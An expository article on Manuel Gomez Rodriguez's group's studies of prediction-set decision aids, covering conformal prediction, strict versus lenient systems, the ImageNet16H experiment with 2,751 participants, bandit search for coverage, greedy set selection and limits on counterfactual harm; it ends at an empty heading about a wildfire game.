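# Manuel Gomez Rodriguez's human studies of decision support with prediction sets

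## How a prediction set can help a person decide

Manuel Gomez Rodriguez is a computer scientist who leads a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Kaiserslautern, Germany. He received his doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford in 2013 and joined the institute the following year. Much of his work concerns algorithms that support a person's decision instead of replacing it, and the European Research Council funded one of his projects on the subject. In *AI just needs a little of that human touch*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, he describes the goal as decisions better than those of a human or an algorithm "acting alone". Since 2022 his group has pursued that goal with a decision aid in which a computer shows a person a short list of possible answers, which the group calls a prediction set, and the person has to choose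 from it.

### The trouble with a single answer

Most decision aids of this kind rest on a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, or labels. For example, a doctor looks at a chest scan, the classifier outputs "pneumothorax", and the doctor then gives a diagnosis. The classifier is more accurate on some scans than on others. To benefit from it without repeating all its mistakes, the doctor has to work out when to trust it. People who judge this badly can be less accurate than they would be without the classifier.

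Researchers have tried to make the judgement easier by showing more than the answer, such as the classifier's confidence, an explanation, or its past accuracy. In *Improving Decision Making with Machine Learning, Provably*, a talk on the group's work, Gomez Rodriguez called the findings mixed and said they seemed to depend on the field. De Toni, Okati and colleagues still described them as inconclusive in a later paper from the group, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024). These studies keep falling short of complementarity, where the person using the system does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

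Newer evidence is less bleak, but the difficulty remains. A 2024 review of 74 studies found that human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better partner alone. Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues later re-examined those studies and found that only 10 had told people the right answer after each decision, according to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026). Teams tended to beat the better partner when people got both this feedback and explanations, while explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so this comparison is between differently designed studies and may not show cause and effect.

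Ozdaglar (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on the ChatBench dataset, yet people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational reasoner would have. In the paper's mathematical model, a more capable AI can make a person less accurate when both draw on the same evidence and the person counts it twice.

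### Choosing from a list

Gomez Rodriguez's group instead designed a system that doesn't ask people to make this judgement. In his talk, he said the system "simplifies, rather than solves" the task. An ordinary classifier gives one label for every photograph, however unclear. The group's system might show only "truck" for an easy photograph, "truck, car, pick-up" for a hard one, and four animals for a very hard one. The person then picks a label from the list.

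The group has studied two versions. A strict system requires the person to choose an answer from the prediction set, while a lenient system shows the same set but also allows answers outside it. With the lenient system, a person who spots that the right answer is missing can still give it, but the group objects that good results would again depend on the person's sense of when to follow the computer and when to overrule it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compares the strict version to the automatic systems in aircraft that stop a pilot from taking certain actions. But the group had said in earlier work that an expert might still need to be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances.

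### How the computer builds the list

In a strict system, a list that leaves out the right answer guarantees a wrong choice, so the designer needs to control how often that happens. The group uses a conformal predictor, a method that turns a classifier's scores into prediction sets that contain the true answer with a chosen frequency, called the coverage and written 1 − α. A larger α means lower coverage and smaller sets.

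For a case x, the classifier gives each possible label y a score f_y(x) between 0 and 1, with higher scores for labels it rates as more likely. The method then takes four steps.

1. Collect m calibration cases, which are cases whose true answers the designer already knows.
2. For each of them, compute the score 1 − f_y(x) for the true label. The score is near 0 if the classifier rated the true answer highly and near 1 if it was badly wrong.
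3. Find the ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉/m quantile of these scores. In plainer terms, put the m scores in order from smallest to largest, multiply m + 1 by the coverage, round up, and take the score at that position. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, compute 1 − f_y(x) for every possible label and show all the labels whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose there are 9 calibration cases, with scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.30, 0.42, 0.61, 0.85 and 0.93, and the designer wants 80% coverage. Ten times 0.8 is 8, so the threshold is the 8th smallest score, 0.85. The system then shows every label to which the classifier gives at least 0.15. Now a new photograph arrives, and the classifier gives truck 0.50, pick-up 0.25, car 0.16 and bus 0.09. The person sees truck, pick-up and car. Other choices of coverage would give the same person a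 different list:

| Coverage | Threshold | Lowest classifier score shown | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 (7th smallest) | 0.39 | truck |
| 80% | 0.85 (8th smallest) | 0.15 | truck, pick-up, car |
| 90% | 0.93 (9th smallest) | 0.07 | truck, pick-up, car, bus |

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its true label's score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions when ranked with the nine old scores. The true label makes the list exactly when its score lands in one of the first eight positions, which happens 80% of the time. A poor classifier gets the same coverage as a good one, but it needs longer lists.

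The promised coverage is an average over cases, so coverage can be lower on hard photographs and higher on easy ones. It is also an average over possible batches of calibration cases, so coverage with any one batch can fall below the target. For a target of 80%, the standard deviation of the actual coverage is about 12 percentage points with 9 calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,200. When no label scores high enough, the list is empty and so lacks the true answer. The system can then let the person choose from all the labels.

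### Short lists and missing answers

The 70% setting in the table makes the person's job trivial because it leaves only one answer. But if the photograph really shows a pick-up, the person cannot choose the right answer. Shorter lists are easier to choose from but omit the right answer more often, and this trade-off is central to the group's work. In a strict system, every omission causes an error, even when the person would easily have answered correctly alone.

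In a strict system, a person's accuracy equals coverage multiplied by the share of cases they get right when the true answer is on the list. In another invented example, a person who is right in 80% of those cases with long lists at 95% coverage has an overall accuracy of 76%. Shorter lists at 90% coverage might raise the 80% to 92%, which would bring overall accuracy to 83%. Cutting coverage to 80% might raise it further to 98%, but overall accuracy would fall to 78%. Accuracy can't exceed coverage, and the best α is the point beyond which shortening the lists would lose more correct answers than the easier choices would gain. No theorem about conformal prediction gives that point, because it depends on how people choose.

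### The first system, and its simulated users

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues set out this approach in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022), which they presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023. They also proposed a way to find the best α. To compare values of α, they needed to know how often a person would be right with each possible set, and nobody had data on that. They could get a record of the mistakes people make when they see all the possible answers, so they used a choice model, a formula that predicts a person's choice from a set using those mistakes.

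Write C_y'y for the share of cases with true answer y in which people, seeing every label, answer y'. If the set S contains the true answer, the model puts the chance that a person picks it at

C_yy / Σ C_y'y, where the sum runs over all the labels y' in S.

Economists call this a multinomial logit model, and there is one for each true answer, hence "mixture". Suppose that people shown a truck say truck 60% of the time, pick-up 25%, car 10% and bus 5%. If the list contains only truck and pick-up, the formula gives a 71% chance (0.60/0.85) that they choose truck. If it contains only truck and bus, the chance is 92% (0.60/0.65). Removing a label that people often confuse with the true one raises accuracy far more than removing one they rarely pick.

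The model assumes that removing an option doesn't change the relative appeal of the others. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists and marketing researchers have reported many situations where this assumption fails.

The threshold has to be one of the m calibration scores, so there are only m systems to compare. For each one, the algorithm builds prediction sets for a second batch of cases with known answers. It gives a case zero if the true answer is missing from the set and the formula's value otherwise, then keeps the α with the highest average. Gomez Rodriguez and his colleagues also proved a bound on how far this choice can fall short of the best one. The bound is loose. With 1,200 cases and a 10% chance that the bound fails, the settings in some of their simulations, it is about 12 or 13 percentage points, although the α chosen in those simulations came very close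 to the best. The bound also accounts only for chance variation in the sample of cases, not for errors in the model of how people choose.

On artificial tasks with ten labels, a simulated person and a classifier that were each right half the time alone were right 68% of the time together. A simulated person who was right 90% of the time stayed at 90% when paired with a classifier that was right only 30% of the time. The next test used CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, each with about 50 labels from real people. People alone were right on 94.7% of these images, and the best of three classifiers on 96.4%. The model predicted that a person would be right on 99.0% using the system and on 98.0% using lists of the best fixed length.

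Nobody had used the system to produce these impressive figures. The human labels came from people who saw all ten categories, and the choice model predicted what they would have chosen from shorter lists. The researchers used the same model to choose α and to evaluate the result. They also tested what happens if the model is wrong. In the harshest test, removing wrong answers from the list helped the simulated person only if the true answer was the only one left. The system still helped on CIFAR-10H, because the classifiers were so accurate that many lists contained only the correct label. This is reassuring about the accuracy, but in those cases the classifier is in effect making the decision.

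Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez themselves wrote that reliance on "stylized expert models" put the promise of these systems in question, and they replaced the simulated users with 2,751 real people. De Toni and colleagues later questioned the use of conformal prediction to build the sets, proving that it does not always produce the best ones.

### What "by design" guarantees

The group often says that its systems help people "by design", which is a weaker claim than it may sound. It depends on which settings are permitted. If one permitted setting shows every answer, a person using it is in the same position as a person working alone, so the best permitted setting cannot be worse, on average, than the person alone. If another shows only the AI's top answer, a strict system using that setting just repeats the AI, so the best setting cannot be worse than the AI alone either.

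Both conditions need checking for each system. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group, describes a system that meets them almost exactly. When its parameter ε is 1, the person sees every available action, and when ε is close to 0, the person sees only the AI's top-ranked action. The 2022 system meets the conditions less closely. At its highest coverage, the lists are very long but not always complete. At the other end, because the same threshold applies to every case, the person sees one label where the classifier is confident and none where it is not, rather than always seeing the top label. The argument about options therefore gives good reason to expect that people using the 2022 system will do no worse than they would alone, but it does not guarantee that they will do at least as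 well as the AI.

The designer also has to estimate the best setting from limited data. Straitouri and colleagues claim their guarantee only with high probability and as the number of cases grows without limit. Even then, the guarantee concerns averages, so a person can still get a case wrong that they would have got right alone, because the list left out the answer.

None of this establishes complementarity, because a system can satisfy both conditions and still only match the better of the two partners. For the team to beat both partners, each must correct some of the other's errors. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive this requirement for human-AI teams in general in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. In seven clinical case studies, they also found that a much stronger AI can get in the way because people stop correcting it. With a prediction set, the AI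 corrects the person by removing wrong answers they would have chosen, and the person corrects the AI by picking the right answer when the AI has ranked it second or third. How often real people manage that has to be measured.

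## The image-labelling experiment with 2,751 participants

To find out how real people choose from prediction sets, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 participants on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The participants gave 194,407 answers to questions about noisy photographs. The experiment included a strict system, which made participants choose from the prediction set, and a lenient one, which let them overrule it, so it also tested the group's claim that people do better with the strict system.

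### The photographs and the lists

The photographs came from ImageNet16H, a collection that Mark Steyvers and colleagues built for a 2022 study. It has 1,200 images, each showing one of 16 things, such as a bear or an oven. Steyvers's team added visual noise at four strengths. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used the second strongest, because people can identify many of the images at that level but not all. Participants who chose from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time. The classifier, a mid-2010s image-recognition network called VGG-19, was right 84.8% of the time.

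The researchers picked 120 photographs at random for calibration and used the other 1,080 for evaluation. That gave them 120 values of α to compare, from just under 0.01 to just over 0.99.

A conformal predictor adds labels in the order of the classifier's scores, so each photograph has only 16 possible lists, from the top label alone to all 16 labels. Many values of α produce the same list for a given photograph, so recruiting new people for each value would have produced many redundant answers. The researchers instead collected answers for all 19,200 combinations of photograph and list, about ten per combination on average. They could then calculate the accuracy at any α from the answers people gave when shown the lists it produces.

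Lenient questionnaires had an "Other" option that let participants give any label not on the list. Both versions offered all 16 labels when the list was empty.

### Strict lists against lenient lists

Participants were more accurate with the strict system at every competitive value of α. At very large values, the difference disappears and accuracy falls back towards 76.0%, because more and more lists are empty and people are effectively working alone.

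The paper plots the accuracy at the best α without stating the value, so it gives no exact figure for the improvement over the classifier's 84.8%. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) cite the experiment as empirical support for the idea that prediction sets can bring about complementarity.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from people choosing between several labels, because the paper does not report how many lists had only one label at the best α. Once α is so large that a label needs more than half of the classifier's total score for a photograph to make the list, every list has one label or none.

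Participants' choices from outside the list help explain why the lenient system produced weaker results, even though it let them choose any label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that these participants sometimes identified a true label that the list had omitted. At the values of α that the researchers compared, however, they more often passed over a true label that was on the list, and so got the photograph wrong.

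The graph's legend and the notes that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez published with their code define the larger of these counts more narrowly than the paper's text does. The text describes it as all cases in which people failed although the list contained the true label. That would include wrong choices from within the list, which a strict system also allows.

Even with the narrower definition, the counts can't establish that strictness helps. Suppose that 100 participants answer correctly by choosing a label outside a list that omits the true one, and 200 answer wrongly by choosing a label outside a list that includes it. A strict system would certainly lose the 100 correct answers, but it would gain a correct answer from the other 200 only where the person would have picked the true label from the list. If 150 of them would have done so, the strict system would produce 50 more correct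 answers overall, but if only 80 would have, it would produce 20 fewer. The direct evidence for the strict system is therefore the comparison of accuracy, and the counts suggest a reason for that result.

The strict and lenient versions had different consent forms, and the paper does not describe how the researchers assigned people to each. Differences between the two groups of workers could therefore account for some of the gap.

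### Is a shorter list easier?

To find the best α, the new study replaced the 2022 choice model with a simpler idea, that a shorter list is easier to choose from as long as it still contains the true answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez drew on several studies in psychology and marketing that suggest extra options make a decision harder. They stated the idea in a weaker and a stronger form.

The weaker form is interventional monotonicity. Take one photograph and two lists that both contain the true label, with every label on the shorter list also on the longer one. The assumption is that people are, on average, at least as likely to be right with the shorter list:

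P(right with the shorter list) ≥ P(right with the longer list)

Researchers can test this by showing the two lists to different people and comparing the results.

Counterfactual monotonicity applies the same idea to each decision. When the true label is on the shorter list, anyone who was right with the longer list would also have been right with the shorter one, so anyone who was wrong with the shorter list would also have been wrong with the longer one. Let f(u, v, S) be the answer that a person with characteristics u gives to a case v when the list is S. If the true label y is in S, and S′ contains every label in S, then f(u, v, S′) = y implies f(u, v, S) = y.

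Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 would be right with the long list and 70 with the short one. The average is higher with the short list, so interventional monotonicity holds. Counterfactual monotonicity also requires that all 60 people who would be right with the long list would be right with the short one. If 5 of them would be wrong with the short list while 15 others improved, the averages would be the same, but counterfactual monotonicity would be false. No experiment can check this directly, because the same person can't see a photograph for the first time with both lists.

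To test the weaker assumption, the researchers sorted the photographs into five groups by how often people labelled them correctly, and split the participants into a more accurate and a less accurate half. They then plotted accuracy against list length, using only lists that contained the true label. In the three harder groups of photographs, both halves of the participants were more accurate with shorter lists. On the easy photographs, people were almost always right, so list length made little difference.

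This is good evidence, but it is indirect, because the assumption concerns each photograph and there were too few answers per photograph to test it at that level. The mix of photographs also changes with the length of the list. If the classifier ranks the true label tenth, the photograph can only count towards the results for lists of ten or more. Photographs that confuse the classifier may well be harder for people too, which would make long lists look worse than they are. Sorting by difficulty reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

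### Searching for the best α

In this experiment the researchers could find the best α by calculating the accuracy at all 120 values, since they had answers for every list. A hospital or company setting up such a system would not have that data. It would have to try different values on its own staff, who would make more mistakes whenever it tried a bad one.

Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler trying to find the best of a row of slot machines without losing too much money on the others. Here each α is a machine, and a correct answer is a payout. A standard method, successive elimination, tries every α once, calculates each one's average accuracy, and drops any that is clearly worse than another. It then repeats this with the remaining values. With 120 values, the first round takes 120 decisions and gives one result per value.

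Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez made this much faster by using counterfactual monotonicity to get many results from one answer. Their algorithm starts with the median α. The table shows an invented example with a photograph of a truck and only five values of α, where the algorithm starts with 0.10. The last two columns show what follows for each value if the participant correctly picks "truck" or wrongly picks "car".

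| α | Prediction set | Participant picks "truck" | Participant picks "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | car, truck, boat, airplane, bicycle | unknown | wrong |
| 0.05 | car, truck, boat, airplane | unknown | wrong |
| 0.10 (tried) | car, truck, boat | right | wrong |
| 0.20 | car, truck | right | unknown |
| 0.30 | car | wrong | wrong |

If the participant found the truck among three labels, then by assumption they would also have found it among two, so the algorithm counts α = 0.20 as producing a correct answer. At α = 0.30 the list omits the truck, so the participant would have failed. The outcome for longer lists remains unknown, because the participant might have mistakenly chosen airplane or bicycle.

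After a failure, the inference is mostly about longer lists. A participant who had three labels to choose from and mistook the truck for a car would, by assumption, have made some mistake with four or five. The result at 0.20 is unknown, since removing "boat" might have helped. At 0.30, failure is again certain. If the list the participant saw did not include the true label, every shorter list would lack it too, and the algorithm can mark them all as failures without assuming anything about people.

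In each case one answer settles the result for at least half of the values. The algorithm then moves to the median of the values still unknown, with a new photograph and possibly a new participant, and halves the number again. It needs about 7 decisions to get a result for all 120 values, while the standard method needs 120. After each sweep it gives every α a margin of error of √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of results for that α, observed or inferred, and T is the total number of decisions planned. It drops an α if the top of its range is below the bottom of another's.

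The usual measure of such a method is its regret, the number of correct answers lost compared with using the best α from the start. After t decisions with m possible values of α, the expected regret of the standard method is at most

O(√(mt log T)),

and that of the new one is at most

O(√(t log m log T)).

The O means that the formulas leave out a constant factor. Both bounds grow more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. With 12,000 values to choose from instead of 120, the first bound would be 10 times as large, but the second only about 1.4 times as large. The second bound depends on counterfactual monotonicity being true.

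The researchers used the recorded answers to test six algorithms over 1,080 decisions, 30 times each, without recruiting anyone else. Two were standard methods. Two more made only inferences that are certain, for example that a person must fail when the true label is missing from the prediction set. The last two also assumed counterfactual monotonicity, and their regret was clearly the lowest. The best was a modified version of UCB1, a standard method that always tries the option with the highest plausible accuracy, although the researchers have not proved a bound for the modified version. Both algorithms that assumed monotonicity also led to higher accuracy than the α chosen by the 2022 choice model.

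Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest from these results that counterfactual monotonicity may hold, at least approximately. Their own sensitivity check weakens that argument. For 30%, 60% and then all of the photographs, they randomly reassigned each photograph's right and wrong answers among the lists that contained the true label, which breaks the link between a list's length and a person's success with it. Even when they did this to every photograph, accuracy at the α chosen by the modified UCB1 was only 3.8% lower than at the best α.

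The algorithm still works tolerably well on scrambled answers, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to use it. But this also means that its success on the real answers is little evidence that the assumption is true. The check is also limited because shuffling makes the length of a list irrelevant on average. The researchers did not test what would happen if people did systematically better with longer lists.

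### How far the result carries

The classifier, VGG-19, was almost nine percentage points more accurate than the participants, which favours any system that stops people from overruling it. The noise level contributed a lot to this gap, since people and the classifier were about equally accurate at lower levels. Straitouri and colleagues report accuracies of 90% for people and 89.1% for the classifier at the lowest level, and 86% for people and 88% for the classifier at the next. The experiment did not test real people using prediction sets at those levels, or with any other classifier.

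The group's later simulations partly fill this gap. They paired simulated people who were right 77.1% of the time with five classifiers, three of which were less accurate than the people (69.1%, 72.2% and 72.7%). The most accurate settings still left some labels off the list. However, the simulated people followed the choice model, which predicted the same trend as in real participants but somewhat different accuracy. The simulations also covered only strict systems, so they don't show whether people who are better than the classifier would gain from being able to leave the list. This seems quite possible, since they would more often be right to do so.

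The experiment measured accuracy and choices, but the paper does not report how much participants said they trusted the system or whether they minded the restriction. A script in the released code describes people who chose a label outside a good list as having misplaced their trust. This is an interpretation, and a participant might simply have thought a blurry truck looked like a boat.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge other limits. They tested one task on one collection of photographs, and none of the participants needed specialist knowledge. Their search algorithm needs the true answer after every decision, which may be available while designing a system but not once it is in use. The algorithm also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. It is designed to maximize average accuracy, so the researchers say fairness would need separate attention where decisions affect people's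 lives. They would like experiments with specialists such as doctors, but warn that these would be expensive. Their own study, with ordinary online workers paid £9 an hour, cost £7,150.

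## Better sets in simulation, and the harm of leaving out the right answer

A conformal predictor always lists the classifier's top labels. In 2024, Gomez Rodriguez's group presented two papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS on whether those are the right lists to show. De Toni and colleagues looked for lists that would make people more accurate. They recruited no participants and simulated every user with the group's choice model. In their main test, they fitted the model to answers that real people had given without help. Straitouri and colleagues estimated how many questions people would get wrong only because the list left out the right answer.

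### When the likeliest answer should go

De Toni and colleagues give an example in which answers 1, 2 and 3 have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. The classifier's probabilities match these chances exactly. When the right answer is 1, a person who sees all three answers picks each a third of the time. When it is 2 or 3, the person picks it in 60% of cases and picks 1 in the other 40%, so they never confuse 2 with 3.

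The accuracy for a list is the sum, over the listed answers, of the chance that each answer is true times the chance that the person then picks it.

| Prediction set | Truth is 1 | Truth is 2 | Truth is 3 | Accuracy | Possible with a conformal predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.40 × 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | yes |
| {1, 2} | 0.40 × 0.50 | 0.35 × 0.60 | 0 | 0.41 | yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.40 × 0.33 | 0.35 × 0.60 | 0.25 × 0.60 | 0.49 | yes |
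| {1, 3} | 0.40 × 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.60 | 0.35 | no |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0.35 × 1 | 0.25 × 1 | 0.60 | no |

The best list contains answers 2 and 3 but leaves out answer 1, the most likely one. The person rarely recognises answer 1 when it is true and often chooses it when it is false. Including it on the full list gains about 13 correct answers per 100 cases and loses 24. Without it, the person is right whenever the truth is 2 or 3 and wrong whenever the truth is 1. A conformal predictor can't produce this list at any α, because it can't include answers 2 and 3 without answer 1.

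### Why the best list is hard to find

A computer can try all 65,535 possible lists when there are 16 labels, but with 50 labels there are more than a quadrillion. De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best list is NP-hard, which means that no method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe is true.

The proof uses the clique problem, which computer scientists already knew to be NP-hard. The problem is to find the largest group of dots in a network in which a line joins every pair. In the proof, each dot is a label, and a line joins two labels if people never mix them up. If all the labels are equally likely, the best list is the largest group in which every pair is joined, and a person makes no mistakes with such a list as long as it includes the true label. Anyone with a fast way to find the best list could therefore use it to solve the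 clique problem too.

Showing only the top label always gives at least 1/L of the best possible accuracy, where L is the number of labels. De Toni and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee much better than that. But this is a worst-case result, and the confusions in their proof are much more contrived than those of people looking at photographs.

### The greedy algorithm

De Toni and colleagues therefore use a shortcut to estimate how accurate a person would be with any given list. They calculate accuracy as in the table above, using the classifier's scores as the chances that each answer is right and the choice model's formula for the chances that the person picks it.

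1. Rank the labels by the classifier's score.
2. Take only the top k labels. Start with an empty list and add them one at a time, each time choosing the label that gives the highest estimated accuracy, until all k are on the list.
3. Do this for every k from 1 to L, and keep the best list seen at any point.

Each round ends with the full top k, the only list of that length a conformal predictor with the same ranking can produce. The algorithm therefore considers every conformal list, and its choice can't have a lower estimated accuracy than any of them. This guarantee covers only the estimate, so the greedy list could be worse in practice if the classifier's scores are poor probability estimates or people don't choose as the model predicts.

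The algorithm also fails on the three-label example. The estimated accuracy of a one-label list is that label's score, so the algorithm always starts with the label the classifier scores highest, and it never removes a label. It evaluates {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, and reaches an accuracy of only 0.49.

The greedy method's gains have to come from skipping labels further down the ranking. In one artificial task with ten labels, greedy lists were longer overall than conformal ones, but they were two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label that the simulated person most often mistook for it.

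### Small gains on real photographs

The main test again used the ImageNet16H photographs and the unaided answers that came with them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had asked 145 people to label 200 images each and rate their confidence, which gave at least six answers per image at each noise level. De Toni and colleagues used 800 images per level to fit the choice model and set up the systems, and 400 to test them. They repeated this with ten random splits.

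| Noise level | People alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets (simulated) | Greedy sets (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Most of the predicted benefit comes from having a prediction set at all. At noise level 110, the best conformal sets put the simulated person 6.2 percentage points above the classifier. The greedy sets add another 0.6 points, which is no more than the typical variation between splits. Trying every possible set did no better than the greedy algorithm, so there was little left to gain on these images.

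The gains were larger on artificial tasks with many labels and less accurate users. In a simulation with 50 labels, the classifier was right half the time and the simulated person, working alone, was right 30% of the time. Greedy sets raised the person's accuracy to 66.5%, compared with 56.9% for the best conformal sets. The greedy algorithm may therefore be most useful for problems such as diagnosis, where there are many possible answers and some are often confused with each other, but nobody has shown this with real people.

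The comparison was generous to both methods. The researchers picked the best α for the conformal sets after seeing the test results, which a real designer couldn't do. The greedy algorithm had a bigger advantage, because it used the same choice model that generated the simulated answers.

When De Toni and colleagues compared the model with answers from the group's 2,751 participants, the model tended to overestimate accuracy. If it overestimated equally for both kinds of set, the greedy sets would keep their lead. But those participants only saw the classifier's top few labels, so their answers can't show how people choose from sets that skip labels in the ranking. The greedy algorithm depends on the model predicting those choices correctly. Some of the 0.6-point lead would probably disappear with real people.

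### Correct answers that people lose

Some of the images in the Steyvers study, including ones of cats, cars and bears, were easy for people and hard for computers. All six people who saw them gave the right answer with high confidence, while at most one of five classifiers got it right. If a classifier ranks "cat" far down its list for such a photograph, a strict system removes an answer that almost anyone would have given.

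Straitouri and colleagues define counterfactual harm as a case that a person gets right alone but would have got wrong with the system. An earlier definition, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, starts from decisions made with the system and compares them with what the person would have done without it. Measuring harm this way requires putting the system into use, which may cause the harm. The definition by Straitouri and colleagues starts from decisions people made alone, so a designer can estimate the harm beforehand.

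The 2024 system always shows the classifier's top label, plus every other label that scores at least 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Raising λ increases coverage and lengthens the list, from one label at λ = 0 to all of them at λ = 1. The system is otherwise an ordinary conformal predictor.

If counterfactual monotonicity holds, a shorter list can do harm only by leaving out the truth, so a case counts as harm if

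the person was right alone, and the prediction set omits the true answer.

A designer can count such cases from a record of unaided answers. The harm can't exceed the share of lists that omit the right answer, so with 95% coverage it is at most 5%. It is usually less, because people would have got some of those cases wrong without the list.

Straitouri and colleagues also showed that, under the weaker assumption of interventional monotonicity, the count above is a minimum. The maximum is that count plus the share of cases where the person was wrong when deciding alone and the list contains the right answer.

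An example shows the reason for this addition. Suppose that 70 of 100 people label a photograph correctly on their own, and that a shorter list still contains the right label. Under the weaker assumption, at least 70 would be right with the shorter list, so at most 30 would be wrong. In the worst case, those 30 would all have been right before, and the 30 who had been wrong would all now be right. That seems very unlikely, but the weaker assumption allows it.

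The maximum is often too high to be of much use. With the VGG-19 classifier at noise level 110, it was about 23% for every value of λ, including λ = 1, where people see every label and the system can't do any harm.

### Keeping harm below a limit

A designer may want to guarantee that harm stays below some level, called the harm limit, such as 1% of cases. The paper writes this limit as α, but it is unrelated to the α that sets coverage. Straitouri and colleagues adapted conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an average error below a chosen level.

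The designer needs n cases with known answers, along with the answers that people gave alone. For each λ, count the cases where the person was right but the list would have omitted the truth. Then find the smallest λ for which

(count + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ harm limit.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is harmful. Longer lists can only reduce the count, so every larger λ is acceptable too. With 199 cases, for example, a 5% limit allows up to nine harmful cases and a 1% limit allows only one. With fewer than 99 cases, the method can't certify a 1% limit for any λ, even the one that shows every label.

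This version relies on counterfactual monotonicity. Under the weaker assumption, the designer has to divide the harm limit between the two parts of the maximum. The first part falls as lists get longer, which sets a smallest acceptable λ, while the second part rises, which sets a largest one. There may be no λ that meets both bounds. For VGG-19 at noise level 110, the maximum is about 23%, so no setting could meet a 10% limit.

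In both versions the guarantee holds only on average, as it does for coverage, so one group of patients could suffer much more harm than another while the average stayed within the limit. The method also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which would be hard to defend in medicine.

### Higher accuracy, with some harm

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two data sets. The first was the Steyvers collection, leaving out the noisiest images, on which people did poorly. They count 32,431 unaided predictions by the 145 participants, but Steyvers and colleagues reported 28,997, about what 200 images each would give. Straitouri's team tried five classifiers and used the choice model to predict accuracy. The second data set was the group's own image data, where they could use real participants' answers from shorter lists. They used 10% of the images to choose the acceptable values of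 λ and the rest for testing, and repeated this 50 times with harm limits of 1% and 5%.

Every system that narrowed the choice caused some harm. At noise level 110, the most accurate systems exceeded the 1% harm limit with all five classifiers, and real participants' answers showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm. The excess was probably small, since the researchers note that the most accurate settings had harm close to 1%. The two easier sets of images showed almost no trade-off. These harm figures assume counterfactual monotonicity, so the true figures could be higher.

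The method usually kept harm below the limit. It was cautious and often rejected settings that were acceptable. More calibration data reduced this problem.

Average accuracy can rise despite the harm because the system corrects more answers than it spoils. This is clearest at λ = 0, where people can only repeat the classifier's top label. For VGG-19 at noise level 110, this raises accuracy from 77.1% to 84.6%. The paper's figures imply that the classifier is right and a person alone is wrong in about 15% of all cases, and that the reverse is true in about 8%. People therefore lose about one in ten of the correct answers they would have given alone, far more than they lose with longer lists.

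The problem is more extreme in the three-label example. The list {2, 3} raises accuracy by 11 points over the full list, but in 13% of all cases the person gets the answer wrong when they would have got it right alone. De Toni and colleagues chose lists for accuracy alone, so their algorithm does not limit this kind of loss.

### Asking the person first

Some harm is hard to avoid when the computer chooses the list without knowing what the person thinks. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) have the person propose a list first. The AI then removes unlikely labels and adds likely ones the person missed. The designer limits how often the AI may remove the true answer when the person had listed it, and how often it may fail to add it when the person hadn't. The researchers proved that the shortest lists within these limits use two thresholds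 on the same score, one for labels the person proposed and one for all the others. A label can therefore stay on the list because the person suggested it, even if the classifier alone would have dropped it.

Noorani and colleagues tested this on the Steyvers images too. At the highest noise level, two-label human lists contained the correct label 80% of the time. The combined lists did so 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 labels, while the classifier alone needed 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. But each "human" list was made of the two most common answers from several people, so it was probably better than one person's list. They also measured only coverage and length, so it isn't known whether people would make better final decisions with these lists. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the idea to exchanges with several rounds, where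 users define what counts as harm and each list from the AI can influence what the person proposes next.

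## Tests on another task and by other teams

In the image experiment, each photograph was a separate question with one right answer. Many real decisions come in sequences, where each choice changes what happens next and no single choice is simply right or wrong. In October 2025, Gomez Rodriguez's group published a test of restricted choice on such a task, a game about fighting a wildfire. Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 participants on Prolific, who each played ten games.

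### The wildfire game

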